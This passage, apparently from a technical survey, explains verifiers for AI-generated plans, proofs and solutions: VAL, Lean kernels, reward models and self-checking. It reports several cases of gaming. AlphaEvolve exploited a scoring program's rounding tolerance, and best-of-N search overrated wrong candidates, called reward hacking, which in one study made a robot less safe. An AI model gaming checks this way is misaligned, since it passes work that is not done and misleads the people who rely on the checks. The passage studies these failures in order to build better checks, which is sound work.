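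Anyone who has a PDDL description could use an ordinary planner instead. Fast Downward, a standard planner, solved every problem in the basic Blocksworld and Logistics sets in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a dedicated planner is far more efficient where one exists, but they argue for the loop on problems that no planner can handle in full. Checkers are easier to combine than planners because each can examine one aspect of a finished plan independently of the others.

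The loop also can't show that a problem has no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. It recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. VAL would reject all 54 plans, but the system would keep generating plans until it ran out of rounds, just as it would on a solvable problem that was too hard for it.

### How well do newer models plan without a checker?

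The claim that language models can't plan is out of date, though it was reasonable for GPT-4. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools or feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, compared with 234 for the best of three conventional planners, which had 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, while the slightly earlier GPT-4.1 solved 20.

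Obfuscation still lowers scores, but much less. With random strings in place of all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems and GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight domains, including Sokoban. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names, so familiarity with famous puzzles doesn't explain the result.

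Symbolic tools may add little on easier problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems, with and without a pipeline built around PDDL. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini from 77% to 92%, but Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% either way.

Corrêa and colleagues still needed VAL to find out which plans were valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, including 30 of the 45 in Sokoban, and a model's plan isn't guaranteed to be valid. Running VAL takes almost no computation compared with generating the plan. A validator is therefore still worthwhile for a user who needs to rely on a particular plan, even when the generator outperforms conventional planners.

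A validator is less helpful in showing a generator where it went wrong. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner is legal but makes the puzzle unsolvable, and VAL will report only that the finished plan misses the goal. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models that reasoned for longer got better at telling whether an action was legal and what it changed, which a validator also does, but they hardly improved at judging which states were still reachable.

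### Proof checkers

A proof checker verifies mathematical proofs, much as VAL verifies plans. The user states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof in which every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier results. Writing out every step by hand is tedious, so proof assistants include large collections of tools that fill in the details. These tools are complicated and may have bugs.

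The solution is to count a theorem as proved only if a small core program, the kernel, has checked its proof. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) describes how this works in the proof assistant Isabelle. If a bug in the surrounding tools produces a faulty step, the kernel rejects it, so the bug can't produce a false theorem. Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians and AI companies used for the results below, has a kernel too. A language model that writes Lean proofs is outside the kernel, so its search for a proof can be unreliable without producing a false theorem.

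In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down, or develop a singularity, in finite time. The search took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). OpenAI released the proof both as a conventional paper and in Lean (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). A mathematician can trust the Lean version without knowing how many of the agents' attempts failed, or why.

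The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, relied more on the checker. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. It followed four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, before the proof's release, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

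The kernel checks only one of the four, that the proof itself is valid. The others are that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that the code proves that exact statement. The statement was already in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the one in Mathlib exactly.

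Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for three other possible failures. A Lean file can add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, so he confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An altered copy of Mathlib could have changed the meaning of the statement, so he compared its files byte for byte with the official versions. A bug in Lean's kernel could have let a false step through, so he also ran the proof through independently written kernels. One of them, written in Rust, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

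KIberblick pointed out that nobody yet understood the proof when Lean certified it. Lean had established that the theorem was true, but mathematicians usually also want to know why it is true, and a kernel doesn't check whether a proof explains that.

### Correct by the rules, but not what anyone wanted

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well suited to symbolic checking because experts had already agreed on a precise statement of it. For practical tasks, someone has to decide what the rules should be, and the checker will enforce any mistakes they make.

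Howey and colleagues met this difficulty when they used VAL to help plan operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander that was lost on arrival in December 2003. Their partial domain description had more than 50 actions, and grew to nearly 70 after further analysis. The lander would have worked close to the limits of its battery and solar panels, so modelling power as a few coarse steps would not have been accurate enough. They extended VAL to handle continuous change, which required solving differential equations during validation. With the coarser model, VAL could have approved a plan that was valid in the model but would have drained the lander's battery.

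A checker's rules sometimes cover only part of the goal. In the meeting-planning benchmark, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible in the time available. The critic that Gundawar and colleagues describe checks whether each meeting is feasible, with the right person at the right time and place. That check alone would pass a plan to meet one friend even when there was time to meet more.

A search guided by a checker's scores can make such gaps much worse. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write and revise programs, and keeps those that score best on a program its users supply. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tried it with colleagues on dozens of mathematical problems in 2025, described a geometry problem in which the task was to find a polygon whose vertices are each equally far from four others. Because computers round off decimals, the scoring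 program counted two distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve scored well without solving the problem by placing many of the vertices in almost the same spot, where the distances between them were all so small that the program counted them as equal.

Random arrangements of points would almost never have exploited this tolerance, so a test on ordinary candidates would have measured a false-acceptance rate near zero. The search found the loophole because it kept whatever raised the score. Tao's remedy was to write stricter scoring programs, for example using exact arithmetic or worst-case bounds on rounding errors, and he noted that this took a lot of human effort.

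### What the rules cost to write

Few papers report how much work a symbolic checker takes to write. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) at least gives the size of its checker for a simulated household robot, which is about 250 lines of Python. The checker tracks the robot's location, which object it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. The rules resemble those of Blocksworld. The robot can pick up an object only if it has found it and its hand is empty, and it can put something in a container only if the container is open. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds.

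The figure is low partly because the simulator already had a fixed list of actions. Bui and colleagues also show that a program can recover 14 of the 16 rules from records of which actions succeeded, so people may not have to write every rule by hand.

In tests with four language models on 38 tasks, the checker stopped 206 illegal actions before the robot attempted them. When a model wrote its plan in a single call, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 11 percentage points. More structured planning methods produced fewer illegal actions, and their gains from the checker were too small to distinguish from chance.

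However, on a separate benchmark of 305 household tasks, with its own scoring, checking that steps were legal did not make plans achieve their goals more often. The checker did remove redundant steps and make small models' plans easier to execute. Checking whether a plan achieved its goal was much harder than checking its steps. One automatic goal checker scored reference plans at 8%, even though they were known to run correctly in the simulator. Bui and colleagues gave up on automatic goal checkers and had two people judge 72 of the results.

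For some tasks, nobody can write the rules. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of improving a piece of writing, which has no formal measure of quality. People can still recognise good and bad examples, and a model can learn from those.

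## How is a verifier trained on right and wrong examples?

A discriminative verifier is a model trained on candidates labelled right or wrong to score new ones for correctness. Training doesn't require written rules for the task, but people or an automated process must label the examples. A high score doesn't guarantee that a candidate is correct.

### The recipe

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, worked out the method on GSM8K, which they created for the purpose. It has four steps:

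1. Train a generator for two passes over about 7,500 problems with written solutions.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each of these problems from the generator, and label each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, for one pass over these 750,000 or so labelled solutions.
4. For a new problem, draw 100 solutions, score them all, and submit the one with the highest score.

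The answer key is needed only during training. Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator's training short because longer training improved its single best guess but lowered the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was correct. The generator became overconfident and its solutions less varied, which leaves a verifier fewer distinct options to choose from.

The verifier is a language model with a scoring head, a small component that turns the model's internal activity into one number. A language model normally computes a number for every token in its vocabulary to predict which comes next. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the score and added two parameters that scale and shift that token's number. They also kept training the verifier to predict text, which improved its scoring.

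With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered each problem once. The method didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because the verifier memorised their answers instead of learning to recognise sound reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

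### The loss

Training needs a measure of how bad each score is, called the loss. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

The label y is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. The scoring head outputs a number z, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function r = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a score r between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural.

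Only one of the two terms applies to each candidate. If the candidate is correct, the loss is −log r, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. If it is wrong, the loss is −log(1 − r), and the same score gives 2.30. A score of 0.99 for a wrong candidate gives 4.61, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over many examples. The slope of the loss with respect to z is r − y, so a wrong candidate with a score of 0.9 pushes z down nine times as hard as one with a score of 0.1.

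If the model can't tell a group of candidates apart and 30% of them are correct, their average loss is lowest when r is 0.3. The score therefore estimates the probability that a candidate is correct, provided that new candidates resemble the training examples. Cobbe and colleagues instead used the squared difference between r and y, which has the same property, and found that switching to cross-entropy made almost no difference.

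### Learning which Blocksworld moves are legal

Arora and Kambhampati used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as both the generator and the verifier. To produce training data, a program started from 10,000 random arrangements of three to eight blocks and made at most 20 random legal moves from each, stopping if it returned to an earlier arrangement. Each recorded move, paired with the arrangement it was made from, was a positive example. To make a negative example, they kept the arrangement and replaced the move with a random one from elsewhere in the records.

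Some of these negatives are mislabelled, because a random move is occasionally legal. In the three-block problem with C on A and B alone on the table, there are 18 actions, of which two are legal: unstacking C from A and picking up B. If all 18 were equally likely to be chosen, 11% of the negatives for this arrangement would be mislabelled. With eight blocks, at most eight of the 128 actions are legal at any time, so the figure would be at most about 6%.

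To solve a new problem, the generator proposes one action at a time and predicts the resulting arrangement. If the verifier accepts the action, the generator continues from there. If not, it starts again from the beginning. The system submits the first plan that reaches the goal with every action accepted, or gives up after 25 attempts. Without the verifier, it submits the first plan that reaches the goal according to the generator's own predictions, also within 25 attempts. The table shows the results on 200 test problems, with the last row calculated from the other two.

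| Outcome | Generator alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plan reaches the goal | 37.5% | 65.5% |
| Plan contains an illegal action | 52.5% | 5% |
| No plan submitted | 10% | 29.5% |

Of the plans the system submitted, 42% were correct without the verifier and 93% with it. The paper's text and main table put the rate of illegal plans with this verifier at 0.05. Another table has 0.5, evidently a misprint. When the verifier wrongly rejects a move, the system only has to try again, but a wrongly accepted move spoils the plan. VAL would have caught the remaining illegal plans, but it needs a written description of the rules, whereas this verifier learned only from records of legal moves.

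Arora and Kambhampati built this verifier by training the generator further. When they started from plain GPT-2 instead, 10.5% of plans contained an illegal action. Cobbe and colleagues also got slightly better results by starting from the generator, perhaps because it has already been trained on the kind of text the verifier scores.

### Where the labels come from

Labels based on final answers take almost no work to produce once there is an answer key. Their main flaw is that they mark a solution correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. They also don't show where an incorrect solution went wrong.

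People can label each step instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, then trained the verifier on the labels up to the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because labelling is expensive, they mostly chose solutions that the current verifier scored highly despite a wrong final answer. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

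Even careful people disagree about whether a step is correct. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that 30% of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, were discarded because of such disagreements.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a language model. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, had the model complete the rest eight times, and counted how many of these completions, or rollouts, reached the recorded answer. If three do, the step's soft label is 3/8, and its hard label is 1 because at least one succeeded. They trained on hard labels, which fit the standard training software. A ten-step solution needs 80 completions, and they labelled about 440,000 solutions. The labels also differ slightly from correctness,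 because the model may recover from a mistake, or fail after a correct step when the rest of the problem is too hard for it.

Symbolic checkers can label steps too. Kamoi and colleagues give an example with three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. A model first infers B from A and "A implies B", then infers C from B and "A implies B". For each step, the logic solver Z3 looks for a case where the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. No such case exists for the first step, so Z3 marks it correct. One exists for the second, with B true and C false, so Z3 marks it wrong. An answer key would have marked the whole solution correct, because C does follow from the original premises.

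Kamoi and colleagues used Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label 40,000 steps from formal logic and grade-school mathematics, then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the labeled steps. The training also improved how the models scored steps written in ordinary prose. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 67% to 77% for one model and from 76% to 86% for the other. When the verifiers chose among seven candidate answers, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose much less, from 53.0% to 54.7% and from 64.8% to 66.2%. With only seven candidates, there may be no correct answer, or so many that even a poor verifier picks one.

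*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels the steps of proofs written in prose. A model writes each step once in prose and once in Lean, without feedback from Lean. If a Lean step fails, the matching prose step and all later ones count as wrong. A Lean step can fail because of a badly chosen command even when the mathematics is sound, so a second model sorts the failures into types. In an audit, another model judged that 77% to 93% of the failing steps in the purely formal categories were sound, and the team removed those proofs. But in each of the two largest remaining categories, it judged 13 of 30 failing steps to be sound. Lean checks formal steps exactly, but many of the labels are doubtful because the match between prose and Lean is imperfect.

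Another way to get wrong examples is to damage right ones. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this to plans that chain software tools together, by replacing a tool with a similar one or by deleting or merging steps. The recorded changes are used to label the whole plan, each step and each link between steps. A damaged plan is kept only if each tool's output still fits the next tool's input, which makes the mistakes much harder to spot than random Blocksworld moves. Kamoi and colleagues caution that such artificial mistakes may not resemble the ones that models make.

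### Judging the outcome or each step

Researchers call a verifier that scores whole solutions an outcome reward model, and one that scores every step a process reward model. The loss for a process reward model is the cross-entropy added up over the K steps of a solution:

L = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], for i = 1 to K

where yᵢ is the label of step i and rᵢ is its score. Cobbe and colleagues used something in between. Their verifier predicted after every token whether the finished solution would be correct, and this eventually worked better than a single prediction at the end.

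Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. The two methods can rank solutions differently. A solution with 20 steps that each score 0.95 has a product of 0.36 and a minimum of 0.95. A solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.5 has a product of 0.48 and a minimum of 0.5, so it ranks higher than the first under multiplication but lower under the minimum.

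Lightman and colleagues trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model from GPT-4. The process reward model selected a correct answer to 78.2% of the MATH-500 problems, and its lead over the outcome reward model grew with the number of candidates. The comparison wasn't fair, because the two models were trained on different solutions. The team therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model to label them. Step labels again did clearly better than outcome labels. Outcome labels from the large model also did better than those from the answer key, presumably because the model could detect faulty reasoning in solutions with right answers.

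Step labels seem to matter less when solutions are short. Wang and colleagues compared the methods with 256 candidates per problem. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems each method got right.

| Generator | Majority vote | Outcome scores | Step scores | Step scores with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
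| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

Step scores beat outcome scores by 1.7 to 4.1 points here, but by only 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K, where problems take fewer steps.

### When the highest score goes to a wrong answer

A trained verifier scores some candidates too high, and best-of-N favours those candidates, more so as N grows. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It can happen even when the generator isn't optimised for a high score, because enough samples will include some wrong candidates that the verifier overrates. Such candidates are rare in ordinary samples, so the training data contains few of them.

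In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter verifier chose better answers as the number of candidates grew to 400, but worse ones beyond that.

Later experiments show the same pattern on other tasks. In a small test from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier selected programs whose real quality could be measured by running them. Average quality rose from 0.079 with one candidate to a peak near 512 candidates. With more candidates, the verifier's scores kept rising but real quality fell to 0.104, which was still better than with a single candidate.

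A verifier's errors can make a robot less safe. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested verifiers that predict how well a robot's possible actions will turn out. In one group of tasks about safety around people, the verifier exaggerated the robot's responses. Raising the number of candidate actions from 30 to 75 cut safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18%. This group was selected because it showed the effect strongly. With a perfect verifier, more candidates raised safe completions from 43.8% to 49.8% across all 60 cases and more than halved the violations.

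A verifier's mistakes can do more damage when it guides a search by scoring partial solutions and choosing which ones the generator continues. If it drops every partial solution that could still succeed, later steps can't recover them. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) detected such mistakes by completing the partial solutions many times to see which could reach the right answer. It identified these mistakes as the root cause of the poor scaling it observed.

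*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that more samples eventually lowered accuracy on some datasets but kept raising it on others. Its early-stopping method improved accuracy and saved computation on the first group, but didn't improve accuracy on the second. Dorner and colleagues proved that results with few samples can't show whether accuracy will rise or fall with more, so a developer has to test large numbers of candidates on problems with known answers.

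A more direct remedy is to label the candidates that the verifier scores too highly and train it again. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* did this for ten rounds. In each round, the system ran the 32 programs that the verifier scored highest out of 512, measured their quality and added the results to the training data. The quality of the selected program rose from 0.154 to 0.306, but fell to 0.125 when the verifier was left unchanged. This method requires a reliable way to check the high-scoring candidates, such as running a program. When Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model that chose solutions for labelling, the process was unstable and did not produce better verifiers.

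### New generators and new subjects

A verifier learns from particular generators and problems, and may be less accurate on others. Early evidence suggested that verifiers can still help on new problems. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs on 234 questions, including some in chemistry and physics, from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions. With 100 candidate solutions per question, selecting with the process reward model gave 72.9% correct answers, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

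Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model either on PRM800K or on their Lean-labelled proofs. Both versions write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The version trained on proofs did better on four of five tests. The PRM800K version did better on the fifth, ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble its training data. On olympiad-level proofs, the PRM800K version accepted about 79% when only 30% were correct. When choosing among 16 of these proofs, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, barely better than the 32.4% expected from random choice. The version trained on proofs reached 35.9%, which is still a small gain.

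In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) examined transfer in verifiers that judge programs without running them. Each verifier is given a list of two to five programs and must pick the only correct one. These verifiers also reason before answering. They trained on lists of programs written by models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, in which every wrong program failed at least half its tests. The table shows how often the best verifier, which has 14 billion parameters, picked the correct program. Guessing would succeed 32% of the time.

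| Test lists | Correct choice |
|---|---|
| New problems, same kind of list | 88% |
| Programs from larger models | 84% |
| Misleading edits to the programs | 84% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of tests | 67% |

Changing the generator mattered much less than near misses did. In practice the two may occur together, since Iyengar's results on unit tests suggest that stronger generators produce more near misses. The lists from larger models excluded near misses, so the 84% may be too optimistic for a verifier judging output from a much stronger generator.

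The same study measured how much different parts of the training matter. In the full method, the verifier produces new judgments throughout training and learns from both the right and the wrong ones. Learning only from the right ones lowered accuracy by about 12.6 points at every model size. Using a fixed set of stored judgments instead of new ones lowered accuracy by 23 points for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, which often failed to give a readable answer, but by less than 7 points for one with 14 billion. With stored judgments, the larger verifier was just as accurate on near misses, and each training step cost $7.09 instead of $36.99. A developer on a limited budget could therefore start with stored judgments for a large verifier, but not for a small one.

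Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested 21 verifiers on 1,055 contest problems. For each problem, a verifier chose one of 16 programs. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and choosing perfectly would have solved 26.2%. The verifiers solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best one achieved most of the possible gain over random choice.

### Scoring candidates together

The verifiers described so far score each candidate without comparing it to the others. The simplest way to use the other candidates is to take a vote among those with the highest scores, so that one overrated candidate can't decide the answer. Cobbe and colleagues found that voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

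Weighted voting adds up the scores of all candidates that give the same answer. Wang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on MATH-500 but lowered it on GSM8K, while Lightman and colleagues found that it made no noticeable difference. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that combining a scoring model with voting made better use of a fixed computing budget than a verifier that writes out its reasoning.

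Weighted voting can also reject a correct answer that few candidates share. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows a problem where only one of 16 candidates was correct. A simple scorer ranked that candidate first, but weighted voting rejected it because no other candidate gave the same answer.

The multi-sequence verifier learns from examples how much agreement between answers should count. It is a single neural network layer that takes in the generator's internal representations of all N final answers at once, along with the share of candidates that agree with each answer. Each answer's score can draw on its own representation, on those of matching answers, and on the whole set. The verifier is trained with the same binary cross-entropy loss as before, and it averages the raw scores of matching answers so that they all receive the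 same final score.

This verifier chose correctly on 58.7% of problems from the AMC12, an American school competition, when given 64 candidates per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The best alternative, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, reached 55.2%. When Kim and colleagues trained the same network on one candidate at a time, it did no better than a simple scorer, so the improvement came from comparing candidates. The improvement was consistent only with 16 or more candidates.

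The joint scores were also better estimates of the probability that an answer was correct. On AIME, a harder competition, their average squared error was about half that of the simple scorer. Better estimates make it safer to stop generating early. In another version, the verifier scored provisional answers while the generator was still writing 64 solutions, and the system stopped once one score passed a threshold. On MATH, this version matched the best accuracy of the separate scorers with less than half the tokens.

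The method needs the generator's internal representations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. Kim and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and with at most 64 candidates. Results with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier were still improving at 64 candidates and declined beyond 400, so it is unclear whether joint scoring prevents that decline.

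## When is it worth having the verifier reason before it judges?

The easiest verifier to set up is a language model, often the generator itself, that is asked whether a candidate is right. It needs no labelled candidates, while a trained scorer needs thousands. A verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is called a generative verifier. The reasoning may catch mistakes that a bare score misses, but it can take more compute than generating the candidate did.

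### Asking a model to check its own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this on GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They used 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and its obfuscated version. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours each point in a network so that no two connected points match.

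GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt asked it whether that answer was correct. If GPT-4 approved the answer, the system submitted it. If not, the system added the criticism and all earlier attempts to the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the team replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound verifier, which was VAL for plans and a simple program for the other two tasks. In one version, the verifier reported the first error it found. In another, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the original question afresh up to 15 times, until the verifier accepted an answer.

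| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, first error reported | Sound verifier, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones. In graph colouring it accepted 5 of 118 correct answers and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so an answer it accepted was, if anything, more likely to be wrong than one it rejected. It also rejected 100 of 103 correct plans for obfuscated Blocksworld. When the verifier rejects a correct answer, the system discards it, tells the generator that it was wrong, and is left with a later and usually worse attempt when the rounds run out.

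When GPT-4 acted as the verifier in the Game of 24, it accepted 79% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Only 5% of first attempts were correct, so a verifier with those rates would accept more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

GPT-4's written criticisms were unreliable too. In graph colouring, the criticisms mentioned connections that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

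Stechly and colleagues question a common reason for expecting self-checking to work in language models, which is that checking an answer is easier for them than finding one. A program can check a graph colouring by looking at each connection once, which takes far fewer steps than searching for a colouring. But if a language model answers mainly by recalling similar text, the number of steps doesn't matter, and checking may be no easier for it than solving.

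The last column of the table helps show how much the error messages contributed, which the earlier experiments with VAL left open. On three of the four tasks, fresh attempts without feedback did about as well as attempts guided by the first error, or recovered most of the gain. They also take less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. With 25 fresh attempts, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the colourings, more than with any kind of feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mostly from having many guesses and a sound verifier. Blocksworld fits that conclusion less well, because GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when it was told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when it was told which action had failed and why.

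These results are for GPT-4, and current models probably have much lower error rates. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 plans well without tools, which it could hardly do if it couldn't keep track of which moves are legal. But they didn't measure how often a model accepts its own wrong plans, so a developer who wants to rely on self-checking has to measure that for their own model and task.

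### Training a verifier to write out its reasoning

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained language models to check solutions by predicting the next token, the same way models are trained to write text. In the simplest version, the model reads a problem, a candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" It learns to answer "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for wrong ones. A new candidate's score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes".

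A verifier trained to answer only Yes or No is almost the same as a discriminative verifier. The loss is −log p(Yes) for correct candidates and −log p(No) for wrong ones. Since the model learns to put nearly all its probability on those two words, p(No) is close to 1 − p(Yes), which makes the loss nearly identical to binary cross-entropy. As expected, this version performed about as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better.

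The larger gain came from a second version, which writes out a step-by-step check before it predicts "Yes" or "No". Because the model draws its reasoning at random, it can check the same candidate several times and reach different verdicts. The final score averages them:

score = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | problem, candidate, reasoningᵢ), for i = 1 to K

By default, Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores from K = 32 pieces of reasoning. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake that any one of them may contain. A discriminative verifier can't improve this way because it gives the same solution the same score each time.

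One of their examples shows the kind of error that reasoning can catch. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10. He also subscribes to Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The candidate solution prices the pair at $8 instead of $16, so it gives Tim's savings as $42 instead of $34. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the bundle price, found the error and gave an average score of 0.0015.

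To learn to reason before it judges, the verifier needs examples of good checks, which are expensive to have people write. Zhang and colleagues had another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, write checks for GSM8K and kept those that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak on its own because a check with worthless reasoning still has an even chance of reaching the right verdict. So they also showed Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer, which made errors easier to find. The verifier never saw these reference solutions, in training or afterwards. They also trained the verifier to write correct solutions, because they expected that skill and checking to improve each other.

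A 9-billion-parameter verifier choosing among 16 solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The same kind of verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised the score on the much harder MATH-500 from 28% to 44.6% when choosing among 32 solutions. It needed only about five solutions to match a discriminative verifier choosing among 32, a 6.4-fold reduction.

That comparison counts the solutions but not the checks. Five solutions with 32 written checks each make 165 pieces of generated text, while the discriminative verifier needs only 32 solutions and a quick score for each. The pieces don't all take the same amount of compute, but the method that needs fewer solutions doesn't necessarily use less compute overall.

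Nor does written reasoning guarantee a good verdict on harder material, as the weak results of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues on olympiad-level proofs showed.

### What the reasoning costs

A discriminative verifier processes a candidate in a single pass, while a generative one must produce its reasoning one token at a time, which is slow on current hardware. Generating N candidates and checking each one M times this way means generating N × (1 + M) long texts.

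Montgomery and colleagues measured the difference on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. The generative verifier, Heimdall, was a further-trained copy of that model, while the discriminative verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the average compute used per problem, in arithmetic operations and in time on a single H100 processor.

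| Step | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 24 minutes |
| Score each with the discriminative verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Check each twice with Heimdall | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 57 minutes |

The cheap verifier was a poor judge by itself. With 32 solutions per problem, submitting the one with the highest score got 60.8% right, while a plain majority vote got 66.6%. Combining the two reached 69.1%. The combination that did best averages the scores of all n solutions that share an answer and then subtracts a penalty for answers with little support:

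value of an answer = average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times, so a lone answer can win only if its score before the penalty is far higher. The method beat voting by 2.5 points on this benchmark and by 0.8 to 2.1 points on three others, using about 2% more computation.

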